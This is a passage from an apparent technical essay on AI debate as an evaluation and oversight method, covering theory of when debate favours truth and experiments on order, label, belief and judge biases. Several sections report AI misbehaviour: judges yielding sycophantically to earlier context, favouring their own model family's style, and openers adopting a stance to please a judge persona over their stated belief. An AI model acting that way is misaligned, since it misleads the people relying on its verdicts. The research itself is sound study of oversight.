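independent votes. The kappa of 0.2 to 0.4 calculated from Prasad and Nguyen's vote splits can serve as a rough value for r. At 0.4, six votes are worth two independent ones, and even a thousand votes are worth less than 2.5. A model with 12 debates and six jurors has 72 votes, which are worth 24. The 95% interval for its share of the votes is then about ±20 points. Someone who entered the 72 votes into a standard program as separate comparisons would get ±12, because, as *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) notes, the usual way of fitting a Bradley–Terry model assumes that all comparisons are independent. Going from 12 debates to 72 with one juror each would cost the same number of votes and really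 would give ±12.

Extra jurors still help estimate F, and a panel may judge a given debate better than one juror does, but adding jurors can't substitute for running more debates.

### When winning shows being right

S measures how much easier one answer is to defend, whichever model defends it. It is a nuisance parameter when ranking debaters, but it is the quantity of interest when looking for the correct answer to a question. The same replays can be used to calculate both skill and S, since half the sum of the two log-odds gives the difference in skill and half their difference gives S.

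But a large S doesn't prove that the favoured answer is true. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, the judge ruled 24 times on each moral or otherwise subjective question, with the debaters, sides and order varied. On average, about 85% of the verdicts on a question favoured the same stance. That corresponds to an S of roughly 1.7 in one direction or the other, nearly twice Prasad and Nguyen's 0.93. The paper suggests that the judge's prior beliefs were a large part of the reason.

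Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, ask when debate favors true answers. They assume that both debaters know the facts, choose their own answers and argue as well as possible. The error of a debate design is the distance between the most persuasive answer, which wins, and the truth. A design *promotes truth* if its error is zero.

To calculate this, they define a *feature debate*. The world is a list of facts, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. Each argument reveals one fact, and each debater may make N arguments. The debaters can't lie, on the assumption that the judge could check a disputed claim and punish a false one. The judge starts with correct probabilities and updates them correctly after each fact. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

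Suppose a bridge is safe only if all four of its supports are sound. All four are sound, but the judge gives each an independent 50% chance, so the judge's initial estimate that the bridge is safe is 1 in 16, or about 6%. One debater argues that the bridge is safe, the other argues that it isn't, and each may make two arguments. The first debater reveals two sound supports, which raises the estimate to 12.5% and then to 25%. The second debater has no faulty support to reveal, so it makes two irrelevant arguments and the estimate stays at 25%. This is closer to "not safe" than to "safe", so the judge picks the wrong answer. If the debaters could choose any probability as their answer, both would do best to say 25%, which is 75 percentage points below the correct answer of 100%.

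If each debater could make four arguments, the first could reveal all the supports and win. Kovařík and Carey prove more generally that a feature debate promotes truth if each debater can make at least as many arguments as there are relevant facts, because either debater can then reveal all of those facts alone. If the debate is one argument too short, the error can be as large as possible.

The bridge question is also unfair. Proving the bridge safe takes four arguments, but if one support were faulty, a single argument would prove it unsafe. The same imbalance exists in policy motions that the Opposition can defeat by showing one serious flaw. It would give the Opposition an advantage even when the jury is unbiased and the policy is a good idea.

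In the example, Kovařík and Carey's judge makes the avoidable mistake of ignoring that debaters choose what to reveal. A shrewder judge would ask why a debater with every reason to name a faulty support talked about railings instead. Jurors that penalise unanswered points come closer to doing this, so their instructions may affect how accurate verdicts are, as well as how fair.

For other questions, the result depends on who speaks last. Suppose the question is whether the number of sound supports is odd, the bridge has ten supports, and the judge thinks that each has only a 1% chance of being sound. All ten are sound. After one argument reveals a sound support, the judge is over 90% sure that the number is odd. After another does the same, the judge is over 90% sure that it is even. Each debater has two arguments, and whoever makes the last one can reveal either another sound support or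 an irrelevant fact, whichever helps. Kovařík and Carey conclude from cases like this that if reversing the order changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from promoting truth, since the error is at least half the gap between the judge's two final estimates. An organiser who estimates O therefore learns about validity as well as fairness. But a small O does not guarantee a correct verdict, since the verdict in the four-support example is wrong in either order.

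A debater can also stall. It might reveal a crack in one support, and the other debater must then use an argument to reveal that engineers have repaired it. If one such objection takes several arguments to answer, the debater defending the truth runs out of time.

The theory is more encouraging when each argument is independent evidence, as in a list of pros and cons. Arguments then add up in log-odds, speaking order makes no difference, and both debaters should use their strongest arguments first. But the wrong side can still win if the debate is too short. Suppose the judge starts at 50%, the true side has four arguments worth 0.6 each in log-odds, and the other side has two, worth 1.0 and 0.9. If the judge hears all six, the total is 2.4 − 1.9 = 0.5, or 62% for the true side. After two arguments each, the total is 1.2 − 1.9 = −0.7, or 33%, and the wrong side wins. A case built on many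 moderate arguments therefore needs a longer debate than one built on two strong ones.

Long debates aren't always necessary. Kovařík and Carey also consider questions where each fact matters at most half as much as the one before, and where an argument reveals only one binary digit of a fact. They show that the error after N rounds is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L limits how much the answer can vary. The error is therefore at most L/8 after nine rounds and L/16 after sixteen.

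All of this shows what can happen, but not how often. Real debaters make broader claims than single facts, which may favour the truth. In one of Kovařík and Carey's examples, the judge can inspect only one pixel of a picture that shows either a dog or a cat. One debater says a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says it is the collar of a white cat. Each claim commits its debater to further claims, until they disagree about the colour of one pixel, which the judge can check. A debater describing the real picture should find it easier to stay consistent.

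Real debaters are also unequal, and Kovařík and Carey expect stronger ones to win even from the worse position. In the vote model, if the true answer has an advantage of 0.93 but debater A is 1.5 ahead of B in skill, A wins 92% of its debates when it defends the true answer and 64% when it defends the false one. A single debate with A on the false side would therefore probably give the wrong answer. Repeating the debate many times with the sides exchanged would show which answer the jurors find easier to believe, because A would win more often when defending that answer.

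## Experiments on side, speaking order and labels

The model of a single vote has one term for the side and one for the speaking order. In practice each term covers several things, and some studies that seem to contradict each other measured different ones. Take model B, which argued against free public transport in the invented debate. Five things about its role could affect the verdict:

- its *stance*, the claim that cities should keep charging fares
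- its *speaking order*, which determines how many of A's speeches it can answer
- its *place in the transcript*, which determines whether jurors read its speeches before or after A's
- its *label*, such as "B", "Con" or "Opposition"
- whether its stance matches its own *belief* or the juror's, meaning what that model says when asked directly

The debater who speaks first usually also appears first in the transcript. When debaters write simultaneously, there is no speaking order, and the organiser can print either speech first. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters wrote simultaneously, so the Opposition advantage in their tournament could have come from any of the other four possible causes, but not from speaking order.

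### Labels and the last word in older models

*An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* tested how labels and speaking last affect a judge's verdicts, using debates that people had written on debate.org. Its balanced sample contained 1,300 debates, with Pro speaking last in half and Con in the other half. Within each half, the website's audience had given each side the same number of wins. A judge that agreed with the audience would therefore give Con 50% of the wins, whichever side spoke last.

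With Pro labelled "A" and Con labelled "B", GPT-3.5 gave Con 39% of the wins when Pro had the last word and 67% when Con had it. With the labels "1" for Pro and "-1" for Con, those figures rose to 63% and 89%. Changing the labels affected the results nearly as much as changing who had the last word. GPT-3.5 also favoured whichever label came second in the verdict question.

Labels also affected GPT-4's verdicts. On a sample with debate.org's natural mix of winners, GPT-4 agreed with the audience most often when the labels were "1" and "-1" (86.2%) and least often when they were "Pro" and "Con" (79.7%). The same "1" and "-1" labels produced GPT-3.5's lowest agreement, 72.1%. GPT-3.5 still leaned towards Pro after the researchers shuffled both the labels and their positions. This lean was the opposite of the one in Prasad and Nguyen's tournament.

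### What the debaters believe

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, added the debaters' beliefs as a variable. They started with 300 questions that have no answer key, most of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times, requesting a clear stance in at most 50 words, and treated each model's most frequent answer as its belief. Then they paraphrased the questions and dropped any on which a model gave inconsistent answers, which left 145.

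This is belief only in the sense that the model keeps giving the same answer. The filter also favoured questions that the models find easy. One question that passed the filter was whether a judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go.

Each debater then gave three speeches of about 200 words, and a single weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. Haiku gave 24 verdicts per question in the simultaneous debates, with stances and printing orders balanced. In the sequential debates, each pair debated each question twice, with a different model opening each time, so Haiku gave 12 verdicts per question.

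In both formats, all four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed than when they argued against it. Carro and colleagues say this supports the idea that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

Shared beliefs could also explain this result. Carro and colleagues sorted the questions by the moral norms in conflict, and their groups suggest that the four models mostly held the same beliefs. For example, the models consistently put obeying the law above keeping a promise. If every debater believes the same stance, a model arguing for its belief also has the more popular stance, and perhaps the easier one to defend. It would then win more of these debates even if belief had no effect on how well it argued. Questions on which the debaters disagree would separate the two explanations, because the same stance would match one debater's belief and conflict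 with the other's.

On an average question, about 85% of Haiku's 24 simultaneous verdicts favoured the same stance. Coin tosses would give about 58%, since one stance usually gets a few more than half the votes by chance. For the 12 sequential verdicts, the figure was 85.9%, compared with about 61% for coin tosses.

Carro and colleagues think Haiku's own beliefs contributed to its consistency, but they did not measure those beliefs, and Haiku would have been just as consistent if one stance had the better arguments. Asking Haiku the 145 questions before any debate would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The researchers also tested *consultancy*, in which one model argues for a stance and the judge asks it questions. Haiku was less consistent in this setting, at 77.7% over eight verdicts, where coin flips would give about 64%. A lone advocate apparently moved Haiku away from its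 usual answer more easily than a debater facing an opponent did.

Another of their results seems to contradict the finding on belief. They gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the stance that model believed and one against it, without telling it which was which. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the model's belief as more relevant, clearer and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues note that people find lying demanding and tend to tell longer, more elaborate stories when they lie, but doubt that this applies to language models.

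The two judges may have answered different questions. Haiku had to end by naming "the right stance", so a well-argued case for a stance it judged implausible would still lose. GPT-5-chat only had to say which argument was clearer, or which cited more evidence. A debater with the less popular stance may also need more evidence to make its case. If this is right, Haiku's verdicts on these questions don't reliably show who argued better, which is what a ranking of debaters is supposed to measure.

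### The second speaker's advantage

Each pair of models had 290 sequential debates, two on each of the 145 questions. If the order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of them, and the total would rarely fall outside 128 to 162 by chance. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won far more than that. The exception was the pairing of GPT-o3, the strongest debater, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the weakest.

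Some of this advantage probably came from the stance the second speaker was given. In the sequential debates, the opener chose its stance and the second speaker got the other one. Before the opener chose, Carro and colleagues told it that the judge was a person whose views conflicted with its belief, such as a vindictive person who liked vigilante justice. The opener often picked the stance this person would like over the one it believed, even though Haiku, the actual judge, had no such persona. The second speaker therefore often got the stance the opener believed, which tended to win anyway.

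Having each model open once doesn't fully separate the effect of speaking order from the effect of stance. If both models would choose the same stance, that stance opens both debates, and if it is weak, its losses look like a disadvantage of speaking first. If the models choose opposite stances, each stance opens once, so stance and skill cancel and the second speaker's wins measure the order effect. Counting only the questions where the models choose opposite stances would give a better estimate without any new debates.

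### Reversing the order on 200 news items

In *Debate-to-Detect*, Han, Zheng and Tang (2025) found much less sensitivity to order. In their system, one team of GPT-4o debaters argues that a news item is real and another argues that it is fake. Five GPT-4o judges each score one criterion (factuality, source reliability, reasoning, clarity or ethics) by dividing seven points between the teams. The team with the higher total wins.

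The team arguing "real" normally speaks first. Han and colleagues reversed the order for 100 real and 100 fake items, and the verdict changed on 12 of the 200. In a separate test, they replaced the labels "Affirmative" and "Negative" with "Supporter" and "Skeptic", and the verdict changed on nine. In all 21 cases the score moved by five points or less, so these debates were close.

| Change | Fake items with a new verdict (of 100) | Real items with a new verdict (of 100) |
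|---|---|---|
| Other team opens | 7 | 5 |
| New labels | 5 | 4 |

Some of these changes would have happened anyway. The debaters' wording varied from run to run because of the setting used, so a close debate can go the other way even when nothing is changed. Han and colleagues report no unchanged rerun, so 12 changes in 200 could mean a small order effect or none. The count also doesn't show the direction of the changes. Twelve in favour of the second speaker would suggest a bias, while six each way would look like noise.

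The count can also be low even when order has a real effect, because many news items have lopsided evidence. Suppose speaking last adds 0.3 to a side's log-odds and speaking first subtracts 0.3. In an even debate, moving that side from last to first lowers its chance of winning from 57% to 43%. If the evidence alone would give it a 95% chance, the same move only lowers it from 96% to 93%. The bias is the same in both debates, but it would seldom change the verdict in the lopsided one. Han and colleagues' result therefore suggests that order rarely matters when this system checks facts. It is weaker evidence about close policy debates, and it comes from a single 2024 model.

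The label test also can't rule out a judge that prefers the positive-sounding side, because "Supporter" is still the more positive word and still belongs to the team arguing "real". Swapping two neutral labels, such as "A" and "B", would be a better test. Swapping "Pro" and "Con" would not be, because the speeches reveal which side each team is on, and a mismatched label may confuse the judge. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* tested the "Pro" and "Con" swap with GPT-3.5 and suggested that confusion may have lowered the model's accuracy.

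### Where an argument sits in the transcript

An argument's place and length can also affect how well a juror follows it, even if the juror has no preference for a side. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, gave four models from 2024 a list of the arguments in a debate and asked them to rank the arguments by strength. They compared each ranking with one calculated by a formula from which arguments attack or support which. The formula starts every argument at a strength of 0.5, then raises it for supporters and lowers it for attackers, with stronger attackers lowering it more.

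The models did poorly with plain instructions on 19 short debates from the website Debatepedia, each with about 13 arguments. The table shows the correlation between their rankings and the formula's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Sanayei and colleagues calculated it separately for each quarter of the arguments.

| Quarter of the arguments | By place (earliest to latest), plain instructions | By place, with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning | By length (shortest to longest), plain instructions | By length, with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning |
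|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Second | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Third | −0.04 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Fourth | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.63 |

Better instructions nearly removed the differences by length. The differences by place remained, with the earliest arguments now the worst ranked.

Sanayei and colleagues also shuffled the arguments without changing which ones attacked or supported which. The formula's ranking stays the same after such a shuffle, but Llama 3 70B, the only model they tested this way, mostly did worse. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, its correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the Debatepedia debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on arguments from the play *Twelve Angry Men*. The model had relied partly on the conversation's natural order to work out which arguments responded to which.

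These figures measure agreement with a formula. They suggest that a juror may misjudge an argument because of where it appears, but they don't show that the models overrated late or short arguments. Position-based mistakes can hurt either side, and alternating which side is printed first would not necessarily correct them.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that its model judges favoured longer arguments even when these were worse and less persuasive. In early experiments, the researchers therefore struggled to tell whether a new prompt had improved the debates or only lengthened the speeches.

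### When the first speaker does better

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports the clearest first-speaker advantage. In an experiment from October 2026, 369 people each read one debate between two language models about who was guilty in a detective story. They judged correctly 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the 72 cases where neither debater was instructed to use a rhetorical trick, at 75% against 32%.

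However, the experiment used only four stories, and the order was fixed within each story. The correct side opened in two of them and spoke second in the other two. Among the participants who explained their choice, 72% and 66% were right on the two stories where the correct side opened, and 51% and 29% on the others. The order may have caused this difference, or the two stories where the correct side opened may have been easier. Even if order had no effect, a random assignment would put the correct side first in the two easiest stories one time in six. Running every story in both orders would separate the effect of order from the difficulty of the stories.

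Six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, judged the same four debates without rhetorical tricks. In the votes the paper lists, the models chose the second speaker 15 times out of 24, whereas the people had leaned toward the first. The models were right in five of 12 votes when the correct side spoke first and in eight of 12 when it spoke second. But 24 votes on four debates are far too few to establish a bias, and the models differed from each other. GPT-5.4 named the real culprit all four times, while GPT-4.1 Mini chose the second speaker all four times.

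First-speaker and second-speaker advantages can both be real, because speaking order has at least two effects. The second speaker gets a *reply advantage*, because in a sequential debate of three rounds it can answer all three of its opponent's speeches, while the first speaker can answer only two. Reading order could favor either speaker, because jurors might remember the last speech best or might judge everything by the first account they read.

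Let R be the reply advantage and P the advantage of being read second, both in log-odds. The second speaker's advantage is R + P in a sequential debate and P in a simultaneous one. If R is 0.5 and P is −0.3, meaning the juror is somewhat swayed by first impressions, then between equal debaters with equally easy stances, the second speaker wins 55% of sequential debates (log-odds 0.2), but the side printed second wins only 43% of simultaneous ones (log-odds −0.3).

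The detective debates gave the second speaker little chance to benefit from speaking last. Both sides opened by stating facts without arguing, then made their main arguments without answering each other, and could introduce no new evidence in their rebuttals. Any effect of speaking order would then mostly favor the first speaker, whose account may have shaped the views of participants who had never seen the story. On debate.org, where people took turns and could answer each other freely, a rule that named the last speaker as the winner matched the audience's choice 67.5% of the time. Con usually spoke last there, so arguing Con, rather than speaking last, may explain part of this result.

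Carro and colleagues used both formats with the same judge, which is the right design for separating R from P. They averaged over the two printing orders of their simultaneous debates, which keeps P out of the ratings but hides its size.

### What each remedy removes

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous speeches | Reply advantage | Stance, place in the transcript, label, beliefs | No extra debates or votes, but nobody can answer the final speeches |
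| Judging each simultaneous transcript in both printing orders | Average effect of place | Stance, label, beliefs | Twice the votes |
| Repeating a sequential debate with the other side opening | Average effect of speaking order and place | Stance, label, beliefs | Twice the debates and votes |
| Neutral labels | Associations of words such as "Pro" | A preference for "A" over "B", and everything the speeches reveal | None |
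| Swapping neutral labels | Preference for one label | Stance, order, beliefs | Twice the votes |
| Replaying with sides swapped | Average advantage of the stance, when comparing debaters | Order, if one debater opens both times; differences in how well debaters argue against their beliefs | Twice the debates and votes |

Simultaneous speeches are easy to set up, but they change the skill that the debate measures, because a debater that is good at quick replies loses some of its advantage. In Carro and colleagues' simultaneous debates, GPT-4o was rated 53 Elo points above Gemini 2.0 Flash (−35 against −88). In the sequential debates, it was rated 6 points below (−60 against −54). The six-point gap may well be noise, but the order of these two models did depend on the format. Forbidding new arguments in the final round reduces the harm from unanswered speeches.

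Having each juror judge a transcript in both orders removes the bias from reading order, but it can't recover the information lost to that bias. If a juror always picks the side it reads last, its two votes cancel out. This method also doubles the number of votes. Splitting the panel between the two orders would balance them without extra votes. Prasad and Nguyen's jury had two copies of each of three models, so one copy of each could have read the Opposition's speeches first.

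The remedies can also be combined. With simultaneous speeches, an organiser needs two debates per pair and motion, one for each assignment of sides. Printing each debate in both orders and with both assignments of labels gives eight transcripts, or 48 votes from six jurors. With sequential speeches, the organiser needs four debates for the same eight transcripts. Choosing the printing order and labels at random for each debate balances them over a long tournament without extra votes, but any single verdict may still depend on the order and labels chosen.

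In the sequential debates, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-o3 had almost the same rating when each argued for what it believed, but GPT-o3 was rated about 100 points higher overall because Claude did much worse when arguing against its beliefs. This difference would not have appeared if the models had always chosen their own sides. Organisers who want to know how well a model can argue any case should therefore assign the sides and replay each debate with them swapped. If they only care how well it defends what it believes, the debates against its beliefs are irrelevant.

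None of these remedies corrects for the juror's own beliefs when the aim is to find the right answer, because the juror prefers the same answer in every replay. Revealing that preference requires asking the juror for its answer both before and after the debate.

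## Experiments on which model argues and which model judges

An organiser can balance sides and speaking order by rerunning a debate, but the same models still argue and vote. One debater may be the better advocate. One juror may miss differences between arguments that another detects. A juror may also favour a debater from its own model family, or react to a model name in the transcript.

### How much a better advocate changes the verdict

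Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much the quality of legal argument sways AI judges. They used 15 appeal cases in which at least one human judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They treated a dissent as a sign that competent lawyers could defend either answer, so these cases have no single correct answer.

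GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each model wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, and wrote half of these arguments after reading a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. Suttle and Lillis then randomly drew a case and one argument for each side, always from two different advocates. They gave the same prompts, without the advocates' names, to 20 judge set-ups, which consisted of ten models or pairs of sibling models, each with more and with less reasoning.

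Because the advocates argued both sides equally often on average, each would win about half its cases if the judge ignored the quality of the argument. Suttle and Lillis therefore define a judge's *persuadability* by a pair of advocates as

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of cases. An advocate that wins 75 cases out of 100 gives a persuadability of 50/200 = 0.25, which is the distance between its win rate and 50%. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges' scores ran from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate typically won 58% to 70% of the time. For the most unequal pair, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and 91%, depending on the judge.

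The low end of these ranges is a little too high because the measure can't be negative, so chance variation inflates it. With about 100 cases per pair, a judge that tossed coins would average about 0.04. Even so, the judge in all 20 set-ups differed significantly from one that ignores the advocate.

On the Elo scale, a 63% win rate puts the stronger advocate about 90 points ahead, and a 91% win rate about 390. The two figures come from different judges that read the same prompts. A debater's rating therefore depends on the jury as well as the debater, so ratings from tournaments with different juries aren't comparable.

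The merits of a case still affected the verdict. Each judge set-up significantly favoured one party in 6 to 14 of the 15 cases, regardless of which model argued for it. In the vote model's terms, both D and S affected the votes.

Better content explains part of the stronger advocates' success. Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each debate a copy of itself, and gave only one side a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The side with the summary won more often in all eight pairings of two advocates and four judges, although only one of the eight results was significant on its own. The summary helped GPT-4o more, with win rates of 56% to 68% depending on the judge, compared with 51% to 59% for GPT-5.1.

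Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments. Both chose GPT-5.1's arguments most often, as the AI judges had. The AI judges had ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did. This difference may mean that the AI judges reward something that lawyers don't, though the graduates' ratings are a weak standard because they agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs.

Whether a 91% win rate is desirable depends on the purpose of the debate. In a tournament that ranks debaters, jurors should respond strongly to skill. In a court, or in a debate meant to find the correct answer, that response makes the outcome depend on which side has the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis told their judges to decide the case, so a jury told to name the better advocate might respond to skill even more.

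### Jurors that cannot tell arguments apart

A low persuadability score can mean that a judge holds to its own view of the case. It can also mean that the judge can't tell which argument is stronger. Suttle and Lillis separated these with two further trials. In one, they reversed the order of the parties in the cases that pitted GPT-4o against GPT-5.1. In the other, they first asked each judge to decide a case without any arguments, then showed it a single argument by GPT-5.1 for the party it had rejected. (Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in both trials.)

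| Judge | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Verdicts that changed when the order was reversed | Verdicts that changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, more reasoning | 61% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 69% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |

Gemini Pro and GPT-5-nano have similar results in the first column. But Gemini Pro rarely changed its own answer, whereas GPT-5-nano accepted almost any argument when given only one side and voted more or less at random when given both. Random voting would have changed the verdict in 50% of the reversed cases. GPT-5-nano also picked the first party 51% of the time, so a test for average position bias would not have detected a problem.

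In the one-sided trial, whether a model could see its earlier decision also affected how often it changed that decision. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of cases when it saw the new argument in a fresh conversation, but in 55% when the conversation also contained its earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to give way to the user. GPT-5.1 changed its decision less often when it could see the earlier one. Organisers who ask jurors for their answers before and after a debate can keep this effect out of the measured change by asking in separate conversations.

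### Agreement corrected for chance

Organisers usually check a juror by comparing its verdicts with people's, using Cohen's kappa to correct for chance agreement. The agreement expected by chance depends on how often the juror and the people choose each side.

| | Person: Opposition | Person: Proposition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror: Opposition | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Juror: Proposition | 8 | 12 | 20 |
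| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 62 + 12 = 74 debates. But the juror chooses the Opposition 80% of the time and the person does so 70% of the time. If their votes were unrelated, both would choose the Opposition in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of debates and the Proposition in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, so they would agree on 62% by chance. Kappa is therefore

κ = (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.32

A juror that always voted for the Opposition would match the person in 70 debates, only four fewer, and its kappa would be 0.

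### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 models from nine providers as judges. They collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026 on three benchmarks, none of which contains debates. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers, along with experts' preferences, JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively better, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

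The table shows five of the judges. The last two columns give the share of repeated runs that matched a judge's usual verdict and the share of verdicts that changed when the two answers swapped places.

| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, RewardBench | Same verdict on repeat, JudgeBench | Changed by order, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 99% | 2% |
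| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 99% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 94% | 25% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 83% | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 94% | 16% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 99% | 37% |

On MT-Bench, the 21 judges' raw agreement with people was 79% to 85%, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The gap between raw agreement and kappa averaged 39 points, compared with about 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Chance agreement, which is Norman and colleagues' explanation for the gap, accounts for only a small part of it on MT-Bench. If the three labels (first answer, second answer, tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figures leave out comparisons that people called ties and the kappas include them. In a jury debate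 that must have a winner, with each side winning about half the time, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Organisers should therefore correct for chance but shouldn't expect a 39-point drop.

The ranking of judges depended heavily on the benchmark. Norman and colleagues give the largest shift as 14 places in their abstract but 15 in their results, where Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. MiniMax M2.7 moves the other way, from 17th to fifth. This is partly because the MT-Bench kappas are so close that tiny differences change the order. The benchmarks also measure different abilities, matching people's preferences on MT-Bench and finding the better answer on JudgeBench. A juror suited to ranking debaters may therefore be a poor choice for finding correct answers.

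A judge can give highly repeatable verdicts and still judge poorly. Qwen 3 8B gave the same verdict on JudgeBench in 99% of repeated runs, but swapping the order of the answers changed 37% of its verdicts. Norman and colleagues ran every judge at temperature 0, where a model nearly always picks its most likely output, so repeated runs tend to agree even when the judge is biased.

They call this the consistency–bias paradox and illustrate it with position bias, which is how far the first answer's win rate is from 50% when the judge sees each pair in both orders. On MT-Bench, position bias was 0.192 for Qwen and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although both scored above 0.98 for repeatability. Qwen's figure is hard to reconcile with the finding that swapping the answers changed only 19% of its MT-Bench verdicts. If the same answer wins in both orders, each position gets one win, so without ties,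 19% changed verdicts can produce a position bias of at most 0.095. Ties or a different sample may explain the difference. The JudgeBench result doesn't depend on this calculation.

Norman and colleagues propose a minimum validation protocol for anyone who plans to use a language model as a judge:

1. Report Cohen's kappa, or Krippendorff's alpha (a similar measure that can handle more than two raters), next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main result.
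2. Judge every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the evaluation at least three times at temperature 0, without reusing stored responses.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If repeatability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The organiser of a jury debate would have to do this with debate transcripts, because skill at comparing two finished answers may not carry over to following an exchange of arguments. The results might also differ for jurors that reason before they vote, since Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning. GPT-5-nano's behaviour suggests that the organiser should also report how many verdicts change with the order, because a judge that picks at random has no position bias on average.

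### Self-preference and recognisable style

The protocol doesn't test whether a judge favours its own model family. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work on this problem, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024).

Jurors from other model families can help separate self-preference from a real difference in quality. Suppose a juror from debater A's family votes for A over B 71% of the time, a juror from B's family 52% of the time, and a juror from a third family 62% of the time. In log-odds, these are about 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. All three vote for A more often than B, so A is probably the better debater, with a lead of about 0.5. The jurors from A's and B's families each differ from the third juror by about 0.4, in favour of their own family's debater.

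This calculation assumes that the third juror is neutral and that the jurors differ only in how much they favour their own model family. They may also apply different standards. If a company trains its models to prefer brevity, its debaters will write short speeches and its jurors will reward them. That preference could be seen as a bias or as a legitimate view of good argument. An organiser would need an outside standard, such as experienced human judges, to decide whether the short speeches deserved to win.

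Suttle and Lillis already have most of the data needed to test whether models favour their own arguments when judging, because Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 served as both advocates and judges. They don't report how often each model did this. Self-preference can't fully explain GPT-5.1's success as an advocate, since it was also the most persuasive with judges from other companies and did best with both law graduates.

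Their analysis of style hints at self-preference, however. Claude made the most arguments per submission of the four advocates, an average of 4.3, and Gemini made the fewest, 3.5. When one side made more arguments than the other, Gemini as a judge chose that side only 43% to 45% of the time, while Claude chose it 52% of the time. Each leaned towards its own way of writing, even though the prompts named no models. The evidence is weak because Claude's 52% could easily be chance, and the Qwen judges, which had written none of the arguments, preferred the side with more arguments in 55% to 59% of cases. The counts, which Claude made, are also rough. When two people counted the arguments in 50 submissions, they agreed on the number only once.

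Even so, the analysis gives examples of stylistic differences that remain after the names are removed, such as the number and type of arguments. GPT-5.1 based its main argument on the wording of the law in 35% of its submissions, compared with 14% for GPT-4o. Such habits can affect a juror's vote even if it doesn't identify which model wrote a speech, because it may favor that style.

### Visible names

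Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied what happens when models know whose answer they are reading. Their agents answered a question, saw another agent's answer and then answered again. The usual prompt labels one earlier answer as the agent's own and the other as a peer's. When the two answers differed, Choi and colleagues measured how often an agent switched to the peer's answer (*conformity*) and how often it kept its own (*obstinacy*).

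Conformity exceeded obstinacy by 0.608 for Qwen2.5-32B on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, but by only 0.024 when Choi and colleagues removed the labels. The agents were copies of the same model, so neither answer should be better on average, and an unbiased agent would show a gap of about zero. Most models they tested favoured the peer's answers, but Mistral-7B favoured its own on a set of mathematics problems.

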